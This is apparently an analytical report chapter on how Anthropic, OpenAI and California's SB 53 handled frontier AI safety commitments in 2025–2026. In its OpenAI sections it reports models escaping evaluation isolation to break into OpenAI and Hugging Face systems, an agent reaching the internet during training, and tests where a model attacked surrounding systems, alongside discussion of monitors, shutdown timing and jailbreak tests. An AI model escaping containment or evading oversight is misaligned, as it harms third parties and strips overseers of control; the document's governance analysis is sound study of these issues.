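METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before the policy required any outside review. It assessed a pilot report in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). It then examined the automated research section of the February 2026 report, where Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) also published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, which suggests that Anthropic took at least some of the criticism seriously.

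In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much closer access than before, similar to an employee's. The arrangement follows from a promise Amodei made in an essay that autumn, not from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. But it disagreed about the early warning threshold, which METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed. The same day, METR published its study of research speed, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's policy instead uses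 the fastest progress before AI contributed much as its baseline, but the two comparisons are close enough to make the question urgent.

Anthropic said it redacted METR's study of research speed to avoid helping other developers move faster. The redactions limit what the public can learn from the study, though METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR can criticise Anthropic publicly, but the policy gives outside reviewers no power to stop a model.

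METR's review also covered only automated research. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the whole August report but had not done so.

### The threshold and the delay of November 2026

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). An earlier amendment had said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR's review was probably not the only reason for the announcement. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before and published with its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that this model had probably not met the threshold.

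Both statements can be true, because under version 3.4 Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting progress to double. Outside review becomes compulsory when a risk report covers a highly capable model, but Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming a model that meets it, so it is unclear whether review is now required.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was meant to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it, whereas OpenAI's pause in September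 had followed one.

He also said that six weeks was "very substantial" when leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

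To check the delay, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to start training. Anthropic also hasn't stated a test for ending the pause, which it will extend if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Its other new promise is easier to check, at least for someone with METR's access. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

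### Whether the promise ever bound Anthropic

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the best evidence that the old policy shaped its conduct. The company added safeguards when it could have argued that the tests were inconclusive, and it says it built some of them because of the policy. But it also describes their cost as reasonable, and the promise to pause was never tested in a case where the required safeguards were out of reach.

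The timing of the rewrite supports a less generous reading. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of the two thresholds for automated research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later.

The change made little difference to Anthropic at the time. Crossing the lower threshold would have required a written case about the risks of misaligned models, not a pause, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. The higher threshold covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Under version 2.2, such a model would have needed at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not provide it. The threshold's definition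 has changed since then, so the decision of November 2026 might not have counted under the old wording. If it had, Anthropic would have faced the dilemma it rewrote the policy to avoid.

Anthropic then chose to delay its next model over security and alignment, both of which could also have been reasons to delay under the old policy. This shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. We can't tell whether the policy caused the delay, because Anthropic was also under other pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and more than a hundred people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

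The promise seems to have changed Anthropic's behaviour while compliance was manageable, and Anthropic withdrew it before compliance could become much harder. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Its rules allowed the withdrawal. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

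## OpenAI's critical-risk threshold when a model crossed it

In 2026, when one of OpenAI's models reached the highest risk level in the company's safety framework, OpenAI still had a rule about halting development. The company did slow down, but a break-in by other OpenAI models a few weeks earlier had given it a second reason to do so.

### 20% of an unknown quantity

OpenAI's best-known safety promise before then came in July 2023, when it set up a team for "superalignment", meaning research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised this work, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

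An outsider could not check the promise, because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had secured, or say whether that included chips it had ordered but not received. It gave no schedule, so the team might have received a steady share or nothing until the fourth year. It also didn't say which research counted. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, is both alignment work and product development.

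The words "to date" also made the promise smaller than it sounded. If a company has 100 units of computing power when it makes such a pledge and 1,000 units two years later, the promised 20 units are only 2% of the new total.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Kahn relied on about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, and only OpenAI's records could settle how much it received. The four years run until July 2027, but OpenAI would have a weak case that it still has time to deliver, since it dissolved the team that was supposed to use the computing power.

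### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for model capabilities rather than promising a quantity of resources. The April 2025 version, which replaced the one from 2023, has two thresholds for each of three areas in which AI could cause "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Area | High | Critical |
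|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
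| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI must not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model with security controls during development. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

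The threshold for self-improvement has unusually clear numbers, but a company could recognise late that it has been met. The speed-up must be fivefold and last several months, so a company relying on that measure would have been moving at that pace for months before declaring the threshold met. The alternative measure, a superhuman research scientist, is meant to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman". Anthropic's equivalent threshold requires only a doubling.

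The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence, starting with automated tests, and can ask experts for a deeper study. It then recommends what to do based on a "holistic judgment", so no test score alone determines the recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the same division of roles. Outsiders test a model or its safeguards only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it.

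OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. This exception is better than the one in Anthropic's old policy because outsiders would at least know when OpenAI had used it. But the minimum still depends on the least careful rival, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards again if that rival's got worse. OpenAI did not invoke the exception in its main statements about Astra.

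### What OpenAI left open

The duty to halt is firmer than anything in the Google DeepMind or xAI frameworks, but several of its terms are undefined. OpenAI gave examples of safeguards for High models and none for Critical ones. Read literally, the halt ends when OpenAI writes down a standard, although OpenAI would still have a separate duty to have adequate safeguards during development. "Further development" might mean a large training run, a small safety experiment or employees using the model for their work. The framework also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, which mattered in 2026.

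OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This expectation, though not a promise, helps explain why the company left the hardest part unfinished.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, objected that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It also pointed out that OpenAI had promised independent audits of its evaluations in the 2023 version, ignored that promise, and then dropped it. It concluded that the framework was too weak to constrain OpenAI.

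| | High, cybersecurity | Critical, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Partly stated: "reasonably hardened" targets | Partly stated: "many" well-defended systems |
| Evaluation | Partly stated: automated tests and optional expert study, with no pass marks | Partly stated: the same |
| Trigger | Partly stated: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk | Stated: halt development until OpenAI sets a standard |
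| Outside check | Partly stated: if OpenAI thinks it is warranted | Partly stated: the same |
| Enforcement | Absent | Absent |

These grades cover only the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union.

### The July break-in

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, was also involved, and OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called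 the incident a "warning shot", and California sued the company over it in November.

The framework had anticipated the risk that High models might get past OpenAI's own isolation and monitoring. It requires safeguards against misaligned models before "large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't specify whether an evaluation counts as deployment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). After running tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company already had adequate protection but wasn't using it in its own research.

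OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that let them run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume.

### A model that might be Critical

Astra was not involved in the break-in. On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the new model, and it announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's immediate steps were to pause any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, begin monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent, and plan tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations.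 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents the slower development as something the framework required.

That is a fair reading. The framework requires extra safeguards during development if a model has reached Critical or if OpenAI forecasts that it will. OpenAI acted before it was certain, whereas a more reluctant company might have made the mistake of carrying on as usual while it tested for conclusive evidence.

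On 18 August OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and said that the new security work had caused great cost and delay to its research. The 20% is a share of a different and smaller total than the one in the 2023 pledge, so the two figures are unrelated. The pledge didn't list the activities it applied to, but OpenAI specified that the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

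### Designation and release

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the first time it had used that rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the decision. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments, experts watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system.

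The threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, but the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI could have argued that Astra had not reached the threshold, and no outsider could have proved otherwise, but the company chose the more cautious interpretation.

But by then the rating required OpenAI to give up little more. In the same document, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had also restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally gave Astra the rating. So OpenAI never publicly described Astra as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time, the situation in which the duty to halt would have been hardest to avoid. Astra may have had much the same abilities on 7 August. The framework requires a halt when a model reaches the threshold, and OpenAI decides when that has happened.

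OpenAI needed time to test the model and restricted work on Astra during the tests, so the timing of the designation doesn't mean that it was trying to avoid a full halt. The rule still has a weakness, because another company could use a long period of "cannot rule out" to keep developing a model under limits of its own choosing. Requiring companies to treat a suspected Critical model as Critical until tests show otherwise would remove that option.

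OpenAI published figures to support its claim about safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks for harmful cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56% of cases. Astra never did.
- Astra also never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission to act.

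OpenAI ran the test modelled on the July incident without its production safeguards, so the results describe the models' own behaviour. The refusal rate also excludes the effects of the classifiers and account monitoring that OpenAI uses as further protection. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI gave no pass mark set in advance, so readers cannot tell what score would have stopped the release. Another objection, from the 2025 critique, is that behavioural tests are weak evidence against misbehaviour that is rare or occurs only outside testing.

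OpenAI did accept some inconvenience for its customers. It warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, about five weeks after raising the alarm. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that demand was so strong that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

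### The second escape

On 20 September an agent practising search tasks during training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the company took about two and a half hours to stop the agent (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

In August, a month earlier, OpenAI had described a much faster procedure. When monitoring found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were "expected to pause the activity". If the September alert was in this category, OpenAI badly missed its own standard. The August procedure is easier to test than most of the Preparedness Framework because it sets a time limit and OpenAI published the times.

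OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of protection. During the pause it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Good test results for the original Astra evidently did not guarantee equally good results for the next version.

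### What the framework required

The table sets out the main steps in order.

| Step in 2026 | Basis in the framework | Link to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| July: stop research work that could run code or reach the internet | No specific duty | Immediately after the July break-in |
| 7 August: stop Astra work that lacks strict security, and extend monitoring | Extra safeguards for a model that may become Critical | OpenAI was already tightening security after the break-in |
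| By 18 August: pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Possibly required for Astra, less clearly for other models | OpenAI links the pause to the break-in |
| Until 28 August: hold back the largest training run | Safeguards during development of a Critical model | The new security rules also responded to the break-in |
| September: limit Astra's strongest cyber features at release | Adequate safeguards before release | OpenAI used lessons from the break-in |
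| 20 September to 1 October: pause training and evaluation | A duty to review safeguards that fail, but no specific duty to pause | The agent's escape on 20 September |
| Late September: delay GPT-6.1 Astra | Adequate safeguards before release | OpenAI had just disclosed other unauthorised actions by agents |

The two-week pause in August is the hardest to classify. In its announcement, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra as reasons for slowing down. According to Fortune, it told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also noted that the framework had committed the company to a pause at the Critical threshold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connected the pause with the model's escape. On 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to strengthen its training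 systems.

These explanations can all be true, because the same work addressed both problems. Stronger isolation protects outsiders from a model that has already escaped once, and is also a sensible precaution for a new model with better hacking skills. The pause's start date would help to separate the causes, but neither of OpenAI's two main statements about the pause includes it. If the pause began before 6 August, the decision about Astra can't have caused it, though that decision might have led OpenAI to extend it.

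The best evidence for the framework's influence is a smaller step, the extra monitoring of Astra. After the break-in, OpenAI required monitoring during training and evaluation for every model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. Once it suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended monitoring to all other uses of Astra with tools, but not to the other models. The Critical threshold explains this difference more easily than the break-in does, because the break-in affected the rules for all these models. Even without the framework, though, OpenAI might have taken extra care with a model this good at hacking.

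The company was also under pressure from its own researchers and the public. Siddiqui mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers as part of the background to Altman's interest in a joint pause with competitors. A framework can be useful even when it isn't the main cause, because staff who want to slow down can cite an existing rule.

### The preparedness team and the missing rewrite

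The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, printed both accounts and acknowledged that her publication should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing the first version. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

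The two sides agree about more than the headlines suggest. Senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI said that the research leaders in these areas reported to Jain. The disagreement is partly about whether people spread across several teams still count as one team. The framework assigns the main decisions to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board committee, so the reorganisation did not clearly break it. The reorganisation could still have made the work worse if nobody was looking at the risks as a whole, or better if the specialists gained more influence over the teams that build models. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

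OpenAI promised on 18 August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework. On 28 September it published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers be required to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By early December it had apparently not released a new version of the Preparedness Framework, so its first Critical model arrived under the rules it had expected to update beforehand.

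### The November safeguards

OpenAI did publish more about its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, which divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees start using a model for ordinary work, the model can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code, so its behaviour matters more.

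This corrects the main weakness the July incident revealed, that OpenAI's strongest protections came too late in a model's life. The safety reviews are process commitments, and outsiders would need to see their criteria to know whether a model could realistically fail.

OpenAI also built a central system that, according to its *Control Room*, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene and stops models if the system itself fails. The 35 seconds don't include the time spent noticing a problem and deciding what to do. In September, a person was looking at the alert within about 18 minutes. A faster switch would have saved a lot of time if staff spent most of the next two hours trying to shut the agent down, but little if they spent most of it deciding what to do. A limit on the total time from alert to shutdown would be a better commitment.

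Outsiders will be better able to check such claims. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, each within an agreed scope. They may publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. This is an improvement in practice, because the Preparedness Framework makes outside testing optional. The agreed scopes will determine whether the assessments cover decisions like those of August and September. An assessor who could see when the two-week pause began, and what staff wrote about it at the time, could do much to establish its cause.

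### Perplexity as a limit

In November Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*; Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). A week later Altman and Brockman argued more broadly for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company presented as a starting point for shared standards.

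To calculate perplexity, testers have a model read a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and give a probability to each possible next token. They record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that no model could go below.

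This is much more exact than "many" well-defended systems, but companies would first have to agree on how to measure perplexity. Suppose two models give a sentence the same overall probability, 1 in 2²⁴. If one divides the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 8, their perplexities are 2^(24/12) = 4 and 2^(24/8) = 8, even though they predict the sentence equally well. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this problem. The companies would also need a test text that none of the models had seen in training.

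The score is harder to connect with danger because it leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's August pause applied to reinforcement learning training, and the agent that escaped in September was doing a training task that used search. Two models with the same score could also come to differ greatly in how readily they ignored restrictions.

In his reply of 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan added that companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning. The second effect would be especially serious, because OpenAI had just found that kind of training hard to contain. Kaplan has unusual expertise here, having led the 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that a model's text prediction improves predictably with more computing power.

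That predictability is also the best argument for OpenAI's idea. A developer can estimate the score before an expensive training run, and different companies could compare their results without revealing how they built their models. Pachocki's limits would rest only partly on perplexity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity might work well as a signal that a model needs closer examination, the role many researchers give compute thresholds, but as the main limit it would be a poor substitute for tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI identified Astra as Critical by having it attack well-defended software, an ability its perplexity would not have revealed.

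## California's frontier AI law

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. By contrast, no one could impose a defined penalty for breaking the White House pledges, the Seoul commitments or the companies' own policies. But each company still writes its own framework, and can write one that is hard to break.

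### Who must comply

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and have to comply.

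Most duties in SB 53 apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must exceed the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers above the threshold must publish basic information about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets no fine for these smaller developers because its penalty clause doesn't include them.

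Both thresholds are exact, but outsiders often can't check the first because companies keep their training compute secret. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

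### Exact deadlines, open content

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Like xAI's framework, the law gives figures for the harm but not for its probability.

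| Duty of a large developer | What the law fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | It must be on the company's website and cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment | The thresholds, tests and safeguards themselves |
| Comply with the framework | Nothing beyond what the company wrote | How demanding the framework is |
| Keep it up to date | A yearly review, and publication of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | How good the reasons must be |
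| Report on each new model | Publication by the time of release | How detailed the summaries of risk assessments must be |
| Report to the state on risks from internal use | A summary every three months | The company may choose another "reasonable" schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Whether a model's deception has "materially increased" catastrophic risk |
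| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | No exact test | Whether a statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which excuses it |
| Protect whistleblowers | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates | What makes the internal process "reasonable" |

SB 53's deadline for release reports would have made it easier to settle the dispute about Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose model card Google published about three weeks after the public got access. Under the law, a report that late is a violation unless the developer gave outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that it did so for an "experimental" release, but the argument would be hard to sustain for a product open to everyone.

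The Deep Think dispute, which arose after SB 53 took effect, concerned one of the law's less exact requirements. The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each company decides what counts as substantial and explains in its framework how it does so. According to Model Republic, the version of Deep Think that Google released on 12 February 2026 scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google at first relied on Gemini 3 Pro's evaluation.

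The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another company's computers and copy files without its developer having to report it, if nobody was hurt and the developer judged that the last category didn't apply.

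The law's whistleblower protection gives the state a source of information that the company doesn't control. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and lets them go to the Attorney General or federal authorities. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

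### Why a vaguer framework is safer

Suppose one company promises not to release a model until outside experts have tried to jailbreak it for 100 hours, while another promises only "appropriate" testing. Both release a model after 60 hours of this testing. The first has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, while the second can say that 60 hours was appropriate. The law can therefore penalise the company that made the better promise, even though both did the same amount of testing.

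A company's framework must describe the company's approach to all ten subjects. But a California Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. The Attorney General could argue that an extremely vague framework fails to describe anything, but the statute doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

A company can also change a promise that has become inconvenient. The law gives it 30 days after the change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the explanation four weeks later. Critics could argue that the previously published version applied in the meantime, but the law doesn't settle whether it did.

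The size of the penalty weakens the incentive somewhat. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. If a fine is too small to deter a breach, it also gives a company little reason to rewrite its framework. But a lawsuit has other drawbacks, including bad publicity and a court's access to internal documents, and companies will want to avoid these even if the fine doesn't worry them.

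xAI's framework is a partial test of this theory. In August 2025, about a week after setting its 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, according to Model Republic. SB 53 wasn't yet in force. If it had been, the Attorney General would have had an unusually simple case to bring. xAI's June 2026 framework has no such number, as the theory would predict. But xAI kept the number for the law's first six months and was also adapting its framework to European rules, so SB 53 may not have been the reason.

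### OpenAI's two frameworks

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its official framework under SB 53. It still uses the older Preparedness Framework for what it calls "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
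| Highest cyber level | "Critical" | "Tier 3": nearly the same wording |
| Response at that level | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a standard for them | No release while risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and no explicit duty to halt development |
| AI that improves AI | Includes a fivefold speed-up lasting several months | No figure for the speed-up |
| Models OpenAI uses only internally | Critical safeguards apply even if OpenAI plans no release | Covered "in some cases" |
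| Outside experts | OpenAI seeks tests if it thinks a release warrants them | OpenAI "may" seek their input |

OpenAI copied the cyber threshold into the legal document almost word for word but left out the duty to halt. It writes there that it may approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable, which implies that it might refuse when the risk is not, but this is much weaker than an instruction to stop. If the new framework had been OpenAI's only one in August 2026, OpenAI could have kept training Astra after it reached the highest level, as long as it didn't release the model.

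Critics used the stronger wording soon after the July break-in. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the model responsible appeared to meet the Critical threshold. He asked whether OpenAI planned to have Critical safeguards in place "before proceeding further". The same question would have no clear basis under the legal framework.

The legal framework is stronger than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It applies to smaller disasters and covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". In it, OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to write a separate document, because the new framework also serves as a public summary for European regulators. Still, as the incentive would predict, OpenAI's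 firmest promise is in the Preparedness Framework, which California is less likely to be able to enforce.

OpenAI's wording makes it less likely that the Preparedness Framework is binding, but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. The Attorney General could therefore argue that both are binding, though OpenAI would point to the sentence that names only the new one.

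The ban on misleading statements is a more promising route, because it covers what a company tells the public, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI described a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework that it knew it didn't have, calling the policy voluntary would be no defence. The ban is harder to apply to a broken promise. A company that says "we will halt" is misleading the public if it never meant to halt, but not if it meant to and later changed its mind.

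### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic made the same division five months earlier. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separate, calling it "our voluntary safety policy".

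Model Republic describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, because it sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The newsletter draws on the Midas Project's own monitoring of AI companies, so this is the view of a critic with a stake in these disputes. If it is right, the document that California can most easily enforce omits the firmest promises left in the voluntary policy, such as the promise to apply ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do.

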